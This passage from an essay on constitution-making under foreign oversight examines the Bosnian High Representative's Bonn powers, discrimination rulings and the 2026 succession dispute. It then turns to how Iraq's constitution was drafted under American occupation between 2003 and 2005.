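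They may not have had to be so generous or so permanent. Simonovic thinks the foreign powers chose the arrangement that was easiest to push through, and should have pressed harder to give the central and local governments more power and the Entities less. That would also have suited the Bosnian Croats, who had no Entity of their own. Williams and Ramelli want to curb the vetoes, which is close to what the Bosniac side wanted in 1995. Williams once advised that side, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Holbrooke himself said he "wasn't aggressive enough" about the Serb Entity's name. But pressing harder would have risked another winter of war, and the mediators had promised their own governments a quick peace.

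The leaders also benefited sooner than citizens did. They could compete for the new offices within nine months, while citizens' rights depended on someone making the Entities obey. Karadžić kept the title of president of Republika Srpska until July 1996, seven months after a constitution barring him from office took effect. The mediators had created the post of High Representative, a foreign official who would oversee the civilian side of the peace, but they had not agreed on how much power he should have.

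## Bosnia since 1995: foreign officials with power to make law

The Dayton mediators meant the High Representative to be a coordinator. His job under Annex 10 of the peace agreement was to monitor the civilian side of the peace and bring together the foreign agencies in Bosnia. Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, had to rely mostly on persuasion. But Annex 10 also made the High Representative the "final authority in theater" on how to interpret the civilian agreement, and later holders of the post used that phrase to impose hundreds of laws and orders.

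### The Bonn powers

By late 1997 Bosnia's central institutions barely worked. Officials skipped meetings, and parliament had not agreed on a citizenship law or a flag. That December the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organizations that supports the peace agreement, met in Bonn. It welcomed the intention of Bildt's successor, the Spanish diplomat Carlos Westendorp, to make "binding decisions, as he judges necessary". These could include temporary measures when the parties disagreed and action against officials who broke their legal commitments.

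The High Representative, as the treaty's final interpreter, read it as letting him legislate, and the Peace Implementation Council agreed. Nobody amended the treaty, and no Bosnian body voted on the new reading, though the Security Council later supported the result. Defenders of the Bonn powers argue that an official who must keep an agreement working has to be able to break a deadlock. Critics answer that a judge who interprets a contract may not add clauses to it. The critics have the better legal argument, though all the governments that had sponsored the treaty, including Russia, accepted the new reading at the time.

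Westendorp imposed the citizenship law within about a week. In 1998 he chose the flag and pushed through license plates that did not show which Entity a car came from, so people could cross the old front line with less fear. In March 1999 he dismissed Nikola Poplašen, whom voters had elected president of Republika Srpska six months earlier. Poplašen had been trying to remove his prime minister, Milorad Dodik, whom Western governments then regarded as a moderate.

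The High Representative's office issued about 30 decisions in 1998, about 90 in 1999, and more than 150 in both 2002 and 2004, the peak years. Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader who held the post from 2002 to 2006, made nearly half of the more than 900 decisions issued up to 2021. On June 30, 2004, he removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials because the authorities had failed to arrest Radovan Karadžić. The annual count fell to about 50 in 2006. Valentin Inzko, an Austrian, held the post for 12 years and imposed little after the first few years, until he outlawed genocide denial days before leaving in 2021.

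These totals are a crude measure, because an order lifting an old ban and a new criminal code each count as one decision. Dismissal did not always end a political career. Ashdown removed Dragan Čović, the Croat member of the presidency, in 2005, but voters returned him to the same seat in 2014.

### An office that no Bosnian court could overrule

The Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council appoints the High Representative. Its June 2026 meeting included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Turkey, according to *Sukob SAD-a i Evrope* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna. Russia stopped taking part in 2021. Bosnia has no vote on the board. The High Representative reports twice a year to the Security Council, which used to endorse each appointment but did not endorse that of Christian Schmidt,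 a former German minister who took over in 2021. Russia never recognized Schmidt.

In 2000, Bosnia's Constitutional Court established a partial check on the High Representative's power to impose laws. It reasoned that he acts in place of the Bosnian parliament when he imposes a law, so the court can review the law as if parliament had passed it. The court did not claim the right to review his decision to intervene.

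Officials dismissed by the High Representative had nowhere to appeal. In 2005 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticized dismissals without a fair hearing or an appeal. In 2006 the Constitutional Court told Bosnia to find a remedy for two Bosnian Serb politicians whom Ashdown had removed. Ashdown's successor as High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded in 2007 by ordering that nobody could challenge such decisions in Bosnian courts without his consent. Later that year the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from 26 dismissed officials, ruling that the High Representative's acts were legally those of the United Nations.

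The three governors in West Germany also held reserved powers, but they promised to review them within 18 months. Annex 10 sets no date for a review. The Steering Board decided in 2006 to close the office the next year, then changed its mind as Bosnian politics grew worse. In 2008 it replaced the closing date with five objectives and two conditions, a program called "5+2". One objective requires the Bosnian parties to agree on who owns the property of the former Yugoslav state. A party that wants the office to stay can therefore keep it open by refusing to agree.

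### Would local leaders have compromised without him?

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin made the best-known case against the Bonn powers in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003). They compared the High Representative's office to British rule in India and argued that a foreign official who governs by decree weakens the democracy he is supposed to build.

A foreign official's power to impose laws can weaken local leaders' incentive to compromise. A leader who offers a concession risks losing votes to a rival who calls it a betrayal. Deadlock normally hurts him politically too, because the country goes without a budget or a law it needs, and voters eventually get angry. If a foreign official will end the deadlock by decree, the leader can hold out, get much the same law and then denounce it. He may do this even if he wants the law. Bosnian politicians could bring about foreign intervention just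 by continuing to vote no, whereas Cuban factions had to start a revolt to bring the Americans in.

Serbia's delegate used the same argument at the Security Council in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation*. Serbia supports Republika Srpska, so it has an interest in a weaker office. But Louis Crishock, the American diplomat who now runs the office, has also said that Bosnia must not depend on it and that local leaders must take responsibility, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026).

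Supporters of the Bonn powers point to the merger of Bosnia's armies, which numbered three at the end of the war and have been one since January 2006. Ashdown began the reform in 2003 by setting up a commission under an American chairman, after investigators found that a Bosnian Serb company had been helping Iraq with military equipment in breach of a UN embargo. Bosnian legislators passed the army laws themselves, without a decree from Ashdown, but they knew that he could dismiss legislators and that NATO would not admit the country to its partnership program with separate armies.

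The return of property is better evidence, because leaders were protecting something specific. Local authorities had given their own supporters the homes of people who had fled, and did not want to evict them. The constitution had promised in 1995 that owners would get their property back, but the leaders who signed it had done little to carry this out. In 1999 the High Representative rewrote the property laws of both Entities, and he and the head of the mission from the OSCE, a European security organization, removed 22 officials accused of obstruction. People filed roughly 200,000 claims, and the authorities had settled more than 90 percent of them by about 2005. Many owners who got their homes back sold them instead of returning, so the country stayed largely divided.

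Pressure did not always work. Ashdown and the European Union tried to put the police under central control, but Bosnian Serb leaders refused. In 2008 the EU accepted much weaker laws and signed an agreement with Bosnia anyway.

Local leaders did not compromise more once Inzko had stopped imposing laws, as they should have if dependency were the main obstacle. After the 2010 election they took more than a year to form a central government. They may still have been waiting for the office to act, since it still existed, but the constitution's vetoes would reward refusal even if it closed. The dependency argument is most convincing for measures such as the flag, where every side could tolerate the result but none wanted to be seen accepting it. But leaders who lost control of homes or armies by decree are unlikely to have given them up unprompted.

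### Equal peoples and unequal citizens

Judges have been dealing with the conflict between Dayton's guarantee of equal rights and its offices reserved by ethnicity since 1998, when Alija Izetbegović challenged the constitutions of both Entities. Republika Srpska's constitution described the Entity as the state of the Serb people, and the Federation's named only Bosniacs and Croats as constituent peoples.

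On July 1, 2000, the Constitutional Court ruled by five votes to four that Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs are constituent peoples throughout the country. The two Bosniac and three foreign judges outvoted the two Serb and two Croat judges. In April 2002 High Representative Wolfgang Petritsch used his powers to complete the amendments that put the ruling into effect. The amendments guaranteed posts for Bosniacs and Croats in Republika Srpska's government and for Serbs in the Federation's.

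The ruling helped people who had returned to places where another group was the majority. But it did so by extending ethnic quotas to more institutions, and it gave no comparable help to citizens who belong to none of the three peoples.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion from the presidency and the House of Peoples. Both had held prominent public positions. Finci had asked the election commission whether he could stand, and in 2007 it confirmed in writing that his origin made him ineligible. Bosnian courts were unlikely to help because the Constitutional Court had decided in 2006 that it could not use the European Convention to strike down part of the constitution. The judges reasoned that the Convention has priority in Bosnia only because the constitution gives it that rank.

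In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, decided on December 22, 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 14 votes to 3 that the rules for the House of Peoples were discriminatory, and by 16 to 1 that those for the presidency were. The court accepted that the exclusion had once served a legitimate purpose, because the three peoples had been at war and their leaders would not have made peace without such guarantees. By 2009, however, Bosnia had a single army and closer ties with NATO and the EU. The judges noted that power-sharing does not require excluding everyone else entirely. Giovanni Bonello of Malta dissented on both points, arguing that judges in Strasbourg should not disturb an arrangement that had ended so much killing.

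Bonello's fear should be taken seriously, but the ruling did not require Bosnia to abolish every veto or ethnic seat. The country could, for example, have let any citizen stand for the presidency while limiting how many of its members could come from any one people.

Later applicants showed that the rules also excluded other citizens. Azra Zornić, who won in 2014, calls herself a citizen of Bosnia and would not declare an ethnic affiliation. Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniac doctor in Srebrenica, won in 2016 because he could not stand for the presidency from Republika Srpska, which elects only the Serb member. Svetozar Pudarić, a Serb living in the Federation, won in 2020 because the Federation elects only the Bosniac and Croat members, so he could not stand there.

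Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist in Sarajevo, sued as a voter, not as a would-be candidate. He complained that the ethnic and residence rules kept him from voting for the candidates he preferred. A chamber of the court agreed in August 2023, in a judgment that would have put more of the electoral system in question than the earlier cases did. But in June 2025 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, declared the application inadmissible, finding that Kovačević could not claim to be a victim of a violation. That decision left open whether the system is fair to voters, and the Grand Chamber's earlier judgments about candidates still bind Bosnia. By December 2026, almost 17 years after Sejdić and Finci won, the country had not carried them out.

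### Two votes short

The attempt at major reform that came closest to succeeding predated those judgments. An American team led by Donald Hays, a former deputy High Representative, brokered talks, and in March 2006 most of the leading parties agreed on a package of amendments. Parliament would choose a president and two vice presidents in place of the directly elected presidency, and a prime minister would lead a stronger cabinet. The House of Peoples would lose most of its role in ordinary lawmaking, but its seats would still be reserved for the three peoples.

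On April 26, 2006, the lower house voted 26 to 16 for the amendments, two votes short of the two-thirds majority they needed. Haris Silajdžić's party and a group of Croat deputies who had broken with their leaders cast most of the votes against.

Silajdžić had argued at Dayton for a strong cabinet. The package would have created one, but he now objected that the package left the Entities' power to block laws in place. The objection was serious because critics feared that a partial reform would relieve the pressure for a better one. It also helped him in that October's election, in which he campaigned against the Entities and won the Bosniac seat in the presidency with more than 60 percent of the vote. Dodik, who had supported the package, campaigned as Republika Srpska's defender and also won easily. Both men gained from their constant attacks on each other.

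Later attempts failed too, including American and European talks at a military base in Butmir in 2009. Parliament has passed only one amendment, in March 2009, which dealt with Brčko, a small self-governing district in the north. The EU made compliance with the Sejdić and Finci judgment a condition for progress toward membership, but it had postponed this demand by the end of 2014, so local leaders could reasonably conclude that waiting had worked.

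The deadlock has also tied the rights of Roma and Jewish citizens, who have no veto over reform, to a dispute among the three larger groups, who each have one. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat in the presidency four times between 2006 and 2022 with the help of many Bosniac voters. The main Croat party wants any new election rules to prevent this. Bosniac parties reply that its proposals would divide voters even more strictly by ethnicity, and Bosnian Serb leaders will not accept a reform that weakens their Entity.

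The High Representative has amended the constitutions of the Entities but never the central one. On October 2, 2022, minutes after the polls closed, Schmidt changed how cantonal assemblies choose the Federation's upper house. He said this would end the deadlock in the Federation, which had not formed a new government after the previous election. Critics said the change favored the main Croat party, which had asked for such changes and was happier with the result than its rivals were. Washington and London supported him, while the EU distanced itself from the decision.

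### A conviction for disobeying a decree

Dodik, whom a High Representative had once protected as prime minister, became the office's main opponent. By 2023 he was president of Republika Srpska. That June its assembly passed laws to stop applying the Constitutional Court's rulings and to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions. Schmidt annulled the laws and made it a crime to refuse to carry out his decisions, but Dodik signed the laws anyway.

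In February 2025 the Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina sentenced Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, to a year in prison and banned him from politics for six years. An appeals panel upheld the verdict in August. The election commission then ended his mandate as president, and the court let him pay a fine of about €18,700 instead of going to prison.

Schmidt had annulled the Entity's laws and written the offense under which prosecutors charged Dodik for signing them. In 2000 another High Representative had imposed the law creating the court that tried Dodik, although parliament later adopted it. Rousseau's objection to one person holding authority over both men and laws applies here as directly as it does to an occupying general. But Schmidt did not choose the verdict, and Dodik had tried to put half the country outside the jurisdiction of its highest court. An ordinary government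 would also have prosecuted him for that, but under a law its own legislators had passed.

Republika Srpska's assembly responded to the February verdict by banning central police and prosecutors from its territory, but the Constitutional Court suspended the ban. In October 2025 the assembly repealed the ban and other contested laws and named an interim president. Later that month the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik, citing the assembly's "constructive actions", as the Atlantic Council's *Bosnia’s high representative succession dispute exposes a deeper transatlantic rift* notes. Germany and Austria still barred him from entry, and Britain kept its sanctions.

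Paid lobbying may have helped get the US sanctions lifted. The Irish Examiner's *EU risks fallout with US over Trump-linked Balkans pipeline plan*, reprinted from The Guardian, reports that Michael Flynn, President Trump's former national security adviser, had lobbied for Dodik, and it credits the campaign with success. Republika Srpska also repealed its laws and Dodik gave up his office, and the timing suggests these may have been concessions in return for sanctions relief. Both explanations could be true.

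### No successor to Schmidt

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, citing "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington, according to The Irish Times' *US threatens to reconsider role in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). According to Federalna's summary of the Guardian report, Germany and the United States had agreed that he would resign but stay until the October general election. Washington then insisted that he leave at once.

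The Steering Board met in early June but could not agree on a successor to High Representative Christian Schmidt. The United States wanted Antonio Zanardi Landi, a 76-year-old Italian diplomat who had served in Serbia but had little experience of Bosnia. France, Germany and Britain rejected him, and the United States threatened consequences, as Rathfelder (2026) reports in *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt*. Many European governments preferred the French diplomat René Troccaz. On June 30 the board compromised by making Schmidt's American deputy, Crishock, acting High Representative from July 1, with the full Bonn powers. It hoped to name a permanent successor by July 14 but still had no agreement that day, and it confirmed that Crishock would continue until it did, according to Oslobođenje's *Stiglo zvanično saopštenje PIC-a* (2026).

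The disagreement is partly about the powers themselves. The American delegate told the Security Council in May that success meant leaving the next High Representative "with a far more limited set of responsibilities". *Crishock je trebao biti prijelazno rješenje* (Mahmutović, 2026) reported in August that the Europeans wanted a strong mandate until Bosnia had completed the 5+2 program. China wants the Bonn powers to end, and Russia wants the office closed immediately. In July Russia's foreign ministry also argued that the peace agreement does not provide for an acting High Representative, according to Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026).

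The post was still unfilled when Bosnia voted on October 4. At the Security Council on October 30, most members supported the office and its executive powers, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). The council also voted unanimously to keep the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia for another year. The Steering Board met again in Sarajevo on December 1 and 2 but did not fill the post. Crishock said afterwards that consultations were continuing and that the board could make the appointment between its regular meetings, Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026) reports.

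Crishock also had to answer a new demand from Republika Srpska's assembly that the foreign judges leave the Constitutional Court. He replied that anyone who wanted this should propose a constitutional amendment, and he asked the assembly to fill the seats it had left vacant on the court. Under the constitution, an ordinary law could change how the three foreign judges are chosen, but the central parliament would have to pass it, so the assembly cannot remove them alone.

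### A pipeline and a passport to Europe

Bosnia buys all of its gas from Russia, about 225 million cubic meters a year. A planned pipeline, the Southern Interconnection, would link Bosnia to a terminal in Croatia that receives liquefied gas, much of it American. In March 2026 Bosnian lawmakers required the contract to go, without a tender, to AAFS Infrastructure and Energy, a Wyoming company founded the previous November. The Irish Examiner reports that the company has not disclosed its owners and has no apparent record of such work. Jesse Binnall, a lawyer who has represented Trump, and Joe Flynn, Michael Flynn's brother, run the company. Its local representative said it planned to invest $1.5 billion in the pipeline and other projects.

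Bosnian sources told The Guardian that American officials had pressed for the deal for months. European officials in Sarajevo suspect that the deal also explains Washington's interest in who becomes High Representative. State property is part of the reason. Since 2005 a High Representative's order has barred Bosnian authorities from disposing of it without an exemption, and disputes over such land have delayed the pipeline. An official who can lift that ban or impose a property law could be very valuable to an investor.

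O'Brien, the American lawyer who helped write the Dayton constitution, wrote in 2026 that politically connected Americans were trying to profit by weakening international institutions, according to Federalna's summary. He served in Democratic administrations, and the European officials were on the other side of the argument over the candidate, so neither he nor they are neutral. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *3 Questions on the resignation of the High Representative* also links the pressure on Schmidt to the pipeline. Nobody has published an order or a message showing that Washington removed Schmidt to benefit the company. But the contract without a tender is well documented, and the administration has announced that its Balkan policy will seek direct returns for American companies.

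There are also good public-interest reasons for the project. It would give Bosnia a second source of gas before the EU's 2028 deadline for ending Russian imports, and Balkan governments had failed for years to get enough money from Europe. But building a pipeline doesn't require an untested company or a law that excludes its competitors. A congressional aide told RFE/RL, in *US Energy Push In Western Balkans Sparks Tension with Brussels*, that the wider American approach was an effort "to move capital and projects faster than the politics can react".

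European governments thought Troccaz would better represent the EU's interests in Bosnia, according to Mavrak (2026), in *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku*. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in Sarajevo on July 2 that Bosnia's stability was "of strategic importance to the European Union" (press remarks, *Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2026). In April the EU's ambassador had warned that Bosnia could lose access to the European energy market and about €1 billion in funds because of the pipeline law. He wanted Brussels to have a say in drafting the law.

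The EU's interests overlap more with those of the citizens whom the constitution excludes, because the EU wants Bosnia to comply with the discrimination judgments before joining. But the EU postponed that demand once before, when it wanted faster progress, so Sejdić and Finci cannot rely on the EU to enforce it.

Having an American in charge has so far not given the investors what they might want. Crishock said in December that only a law passed by the central parliament could fully resolve the question of state property. He gave no encouragement to Republika Srpska, which wants the property to go to the Entities. Ranko Mavrak, a journalist who covers the dispute, describes him as a career diplomat from the Biden years whom the present administration does not regard as one of its own. In early November the pipeline contract was still unsigned, and Federalna reported that the investors were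 looking for a route around state-owned land.

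## Iraq from 2003 to 2005: an occupier committed to self-determination

On January 29, 1946, MacArthur told visiting Allied officials that a constitution forced on the Japanese by bayonet would last only as long as the bayonets stayed. Five days later, he ordered his staff to draft a constitution for Japan. American officials in Iraq in 2003 also promised self-determination, and Iraqis managed to hold them to much of that promise. The occupiers first planned to use appointed drafters but had to accept an elected assembly, whose draft voters approved in October 2005. The United States still heavily influenced the constitution, mostly by insisting on speed.

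### The duty to leave the laws alone

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires an occupier to restore public order while respecting, "unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". The governments that agreed to this rule saw occupation as a short interval before a peace treaty, during which the ousted government kept its claim to rule.

Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime, goes into more detail. The occupied country's criminal laws stay in force, though the occupier may suspend those that threaten its security or prevent it from applying the Convention. The occupier may also make rules it needs to carry out its duties, maintain orderly government and protect its forces. Experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross treated the two articles as the key provisions on an occupier's powers. Neither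 article mentions constitutions, but if an occupier needs a special reason to suspend a criminal law, it has no obvious right to replace the whole system of government.

Lawyers have explained in different ways why these limits did not bind the Allies in Germany and Japan. Germany had no government left after its surrender, and in June 1945 the Allies declared that they had assumed supreme authority. One argument is that this was *debellatio*, the complete defeat of a state, so there was no ousted government whose laws the Allies had to preserve. Japan still had a government, but it had accepted the Potsdam terms, which called for democratic reform. Its Diet also formally passed the new constitution as an amendment to the old one. The Fourth Geneva Convention came too late to matter, since governments signed it three months after the military governors approved Germany's Basic Law.

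UN Security Council Resolution 1483 of May 2003 recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers in Iraq and told everyone concerned to obey the Hague and Geneva rules. In 2004 the political scientist Victor Le Vine argued that Iraq was in the same position as postwar Germany, according to a university press release, WUSTL's *U.S. rules Iraq under international law doctrine of ‘debellatio’*. Saddam Hussein's government had indeed vanished, but the Security Council did not apply debellatio, which frees an invader from the law of occupation once it has won completely. The doctrine also gives an invader a reason to destroy the government.

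The same resolution asked the occupiers to help create conditions for Iraqis to freely determine their political future, which was hard to do while leaving a dictatorship's laws in place. Zwanenburg (2004), in *Existentialism in Iraq*, examines the argument that the Security Council can override the law of occupation under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Even if the Council has that power, the resolution told the occupiers to follow the Hague and Geneva rules, which suggests that it did not release them from those rules. The most natural reading is that the occupiers could help Iraqis organize a political process but could not write a permanent constitution for them.

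Resolution 1546, of June 2004, changed the legal position again. It endorsed a new Iraqi interim government, welcomed the end of the occupation by June 30, set a deadline of January 2005 for elections and gave the UN a leading part in promoting national dialogue on the constitution. Iraqis therefore wrote their permanent constitution after the occupation had legally ended, though more than 100,000 American soldiers were still in the country.

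### Sistani's ruling

Paul Bremer, an American diplomat, headed the Coalition Provisional Authority, through which the United States and Britain governed Iraq. In the summer of 2003 he planned for unelected Iraqis to write a constitution. Voters would then approve it and elect a government, and the occupation would end only after that.

Jonathan Morrow, in *Deconstituting Mesopotamia*, thinks the Americans feared that elected drafters would come mostly from the Shia majority and would be Islamist and friendly to Iran. Noah Feldman and Roman Martinez, in *Constitutional Politics and Text in the New Iraq* (2006), put more weight on the time needed to organize an election, which UN experts estimated at nine to twelve months. Morrow advised the drafters in Baghdad for the United States Institute of Peace, Feldman had been Bremer's constitutional adviser, and Martinez had worked for Bremer, the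 White House and the American embassy.

Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most prominent Shia cleric, rejected the plan at the end of June in a religious ruling that the occupiers had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" to appoint drafters. He wanted Iraqis to elect an assembly and then vote on its text. According to Feldman and Martinez, he was partly worried that the United States would impose a constitution as it had in Japan.

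Sistani's demand came close to Rousseau's rule that only the people can turn a draft into law. It also suited his own community, because Shia Arabs made up about 60 percent of the population and an elected assembly would probably have a Shia majority. But the Americans could hardly oppose elections after invading in the name of democracy.

They took almost five months to give in, partly because they had not realized how much influence Sistani had. Feldman and Martinez searched a database of English-language news for the year before the war and found 33 articles that mentioned him, compared with 1,195 for Ahmad Chalabi, a secular exile whom Washington knew well. On November 15, 2003, Bremer and the Governing Council, a body of 25 Iraqis set up under the occupation, agreed on a new order of events. The council would write an interim constitution, the occupation would end in mid-2004, and an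 elected assembly would write the permanent text.

### A veto for any three provinces

The interim constitution was officially called the Transitional Administrative Law, because calling it a constitution would have breached Sistani's ruling. Bremer negotiated the clauses on federalism with the Kurds himself, and two Iraqi lawyers worked out many of the technical clauses with his officials. Morrow cites a former adviser to the Kurds who thought that probably fewer than a hundred Iraqis saw a copy before it came into force. The talks still involved real bargaining, and in the last two weeks the Shia parties won a ban on laws that contradict Islam and a stronger role for the elected assembly.

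Just before the negotiations ended, the Kurds obtained a rule for the referendum on the permanent constitution. A majority of voters nationwide would have to approve the constitution, and it would still fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three of Iraq's 18 provinces rejected it. Kurds were the majority in three provinces. They had governed themselves since 1991, after Saddam Hussein's genocidal campaign against them in the 1980s, and did not want an Arab majority to end their autonomy. Sistani objected that the rule would let a minority overrule everyone else, but Shia members of the council signed the document on March 8, 2004, "with reservations".

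The rule did not name the Kurds, so it protected any group that dominated three provinces. By 2005 the Kurds were helping to write the permanent constitution and had little need for a veto. Sunni Arabs, who had dominated Iraq under Saddam Hussein and now opposed the draft, had the best reason to use it.

The interim constitution also required the assembly to finish its draft by August 15, 2005. The assembly could ask for six more months, but only before August 1. If it missed the deadline without an extension, it would have to dissolve, and Iraqis would elect a new assembly.

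### An election without the Sunnis

Iraqis elected the assembly on January 30, 2005. On the advice of UN election officials, the country voted as a single district, with seats allocated in proportion to votes. This system was easy to run, and its designers hoped candidates would have to appeal to voters across the country. But it gave few seats to any region where few people voted.

Most Sunni Arab leaders boycotted the election because they considered it illegitimate under foreign occupation, and an American offensive in Fallujah drove even a moderate party to withdraw. Insurgents threatened people who wanted to vote. Sunni Arabs were about a fifth of the population but won only 17 of the 275 seats. The main Kurdish list, with a similar number of potential voters, won 75, and the main Shia list won 140.

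If each province had elected a fixed number of members, the Sunni provinces would have had representatives even if few people voted. Iraq used such a system in December 2005, when Sunni Arabs also turned out in large numbers, and 55 of them won seats. The UN officials' choice of a single district therefore helped determine who wrote the constitution. They wanted an election they could organize in time, and there is no sign that anyone chose the single district to keep Sunnis out.

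### One month on the committee

Shia and Kurdish leaders had promised to include Sunni Arabs in the drafting. After months of bargaining over the cabinet, the assembly set up a 55-member drafting committee in May and agreed in June to add 15 Sunni Arabs. The new members attended their first meeting on July 8. When they saw the draft chapters five days later, other members had already settled nearly everything except the powers of the regions. On July 19 gunmen killed one of the Sunni members, Mijbil Issa, and some of the other Sunni members stayed away until July 25.

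The committee's chairman, a Shia cleric named Humam Hamoudi, told its members on July 31 that he wanted to continue until September 15. Senior Kurdish and Shia negotiators also favored more time. But the American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, had been calling party leaders together to insist on August 15, and President George W. Bush and his secretary of state had pressed for the same date. *Iraq's Constitutional Process II* (Morrow 2005) gives this pressure as the main reason the assembly never asked for an extension. Iraqi politicians depended on the United States for their security and salaries. On August 8, *Constitution Drafting Update* (Brown 2005) noted that the assembly had a week to pass a draft or face dissolution.

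Feldman and Martinez report that American officials defended the deadline because they thought the party leaders would not bargain seriously until they had to. A delay would also have postponed the next election, and with it the Sunnis' chance to win seats. Feldman had publicly disagreed with the officials in August 2005. A tight deadline can force a deal, as it did at Dayton, but the leaders there spoke for all the main armies in the war. In Baghdad, the group closest to the insurgency had only just joined the talks. Morrow writes that people widely assumed the Bush administration wanted a success to show American voters.

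### The kitchen

On August 8 the leaders of two Shia parties and two Kurdish parties took over the drafting from the committee. Iraqis called this group "the kitchen". It met in private houses and sometimes at the American embassy, almost always with Khalilzad present. Sunni Arabs rarely attended, and Morrow recalls that there were so few Arab nationalists that much of the discussion took place in Farsi, the language of Iran.

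The Kurdish parties wanted to keep their autonomy. The Supreme Council for the Islamic Revolution in Iraq, a Shia party founded in Tehran in 1982, wanted the right to create a similarly autonomous region in the oil-rich south. These aims were easy to reconcile because each party was writing rules for the territory it expected to control. Their draft gave the central government a short list of exclusive powers, let regional law prevail on most other subjects, and allowed provinces to form new regions by referendum. Sunni Arab negotiators feared that this would leave their provinces with little oil and the country with a weak central government.

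The Americans had wanted a stronger central government. On August 10 the head of the UN's constitutional team, the South African lawyer Nicholas Haysom, circulated a plan under which Baghdad and the regions would manage oil jointly. Kurdish and Shia negotiators accepted it at once. The US embassy rejected it because it did not give Baghdad control of oil, and the UN withdrew it. Under the final text, Baghdad manages existing fields together with the regions, and future fields are left by implication to the regions. The embassy had probably helped to defeat a compromise that was closer to its own aims than the final constitution.

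On August 12 the embassy circulated its own draft, in English, as a set of edits to the committee's text. It covered federalism, the courts, human rights and the treatment of former members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party. By then Khalilzad was trying to win concessions for the Sunni Arabs whom the American timetable had pushed aside. On August 25 Bush telephoned the Supreme Council's leader, Abdul Aziz al-Hakim, for the same purpose, but the party did not visibly soften its position.

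The assembly missed the deadline and on August 15 gave itself another week. That extension was arguably a lawful amendment of the interim constitution, but the later ones had a much weaker legal basis. The assembly adopted the text on August 28. Negotiators kept changing it until October 12, by which time the UN had begun printing five million copies.

The public had even less influence than the Sunni members. The interim constitution required the assembly to take proposals from citizens while it wrote the permanent one, and about 126,000 responses had arrived by August 10. The staff could not send the committee a report on them until August 13, five days after the committee had lost its role.

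### A yes vote that could have been a no

A few days before the referendum, Khalilzad helped broker a last concession, under which the next parliament would appoint a committee to propose amendments. The Iraqi Islamic Party, a moderate Sunni group, then endorsed the constitution.

On October 15 more than 78 percent of voters approved the constitution. The no vote passed the two-thirds mark in two provinces, Anbar (97 percent) and Salahaddin (82 percent). It was 55 percent in Nineveh, which also has a large Sunni Arab population, and just under 49 percent in Diyala. Feldman and Martinez calculate that a shift of 83,283 votes in Nineveh would have defeated the constitution, so the Americans came fairly close to losing the vote, unlike the occupiers of Haiti.

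### What the Americans secured

The process stayed within about two weeks of the timetable the United States wanted. Iraq held the referendum on the planned date and elected a new parliament in December. But the schedule did not bring a quick exit. American combat forces stayed for years because the civil war grew much worse in 2006.

Bremer's economic orders also stayed in force. A September 2003 order let foreigners own Iraqi companies outright in most fields except oil and take all their profits out of the country. The order is hard to reconcile with Article 43, since nothing "absolutely prevented" the occupiers from leaving Iraq's investment law as it was. The interim constitution kept the orders in force until Iraqi legislation replaced them, and the permanent one kept all existing laws in force until they were repealed or amended.

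Almost every new constitution keeps existing laws in force, because the country would otherwise have none. The occupiers therefore benefited from a normal clause and did not have to demand a special one. Iraq's parliament could undo their orders with an ordinary law, whereas Cuba could not alone undo the Platt Amendment's validation of a military government's acts. In 2006, Iraq's parliament replaced the investment order with its own law, which was also generous to foreign companies.

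Foreign Policy In Focus' *Iraq's Neoliberal Constitution* contrasts Bremer's program with what the Iraqi drafters wanted, including collective ownership of natural resources, a right to work and state-led development. The final text kept part of this, declaring that oil and gas belong to all Iraqis and that work is a right, but it also commits the state to encouraging private investment. It bars foreigners from owning land unless a law makes an exception, which is closer to Haiti's old rule than to the one the marines imposed there.

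Saunders (2023) argues in *Constitution-Making as a Technique of International Law* that international bodies that assist drafters pay close attention to local politics and much less to the surrounding international economic structures. In Iraq, the UN helped add Sunni Arabs to the drafting committee, but the rules for foreign investors remained in place regardless of the committee's membership.

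The Americans had much less success in limiting the role of Islam. Feldman and Martinez sum up the record as "more democracy meant more Islam". In the interim constitution, which appointees wrote, Islam was "a source" of legislation. In the permanent one it became "a fundamental source", a compromise with Shia parties that had asked for "the source". Article 2 forbids any law that contradicts the established provisions of Islam. It also forbids laws that contradict democracy or the rights in the constitution, but it has no rule for resolving conflicts between these requirements.

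American diplomats lobbied for religious freedom, women's rights and independent courts. Yet Morrow writes that Khalilzad, in his hurry, would have accepted a demand to put clerics on the supreme court if secular negotiators had not told the American press. His willingness to accept it is good evidence that Washington cared more about the deadline than about these rights. The final text gives experts in Islamic law a place on the court and leaves the details to later legislation.

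### Arato on the two-stage method

In *Constitution Making Under Occupation*, Arato (2009) argues that the Americans and Iraqis stumbled on a promising method, adopting an interim constitution before a permanent one, and then compromised it. When a dictatorship ends, there is no elected body to set the rules for the first free election. In South Africa in the early 1990s, the old rulers and their opponents negotiated an interim constitution, and an elected assembly then wrote the permanent one within limits they had agreed. The interim stage reassures each side that the other will not seize power. It also lets a country try arrangements such as guaranteed cabinet seats and drop them if they work badly.

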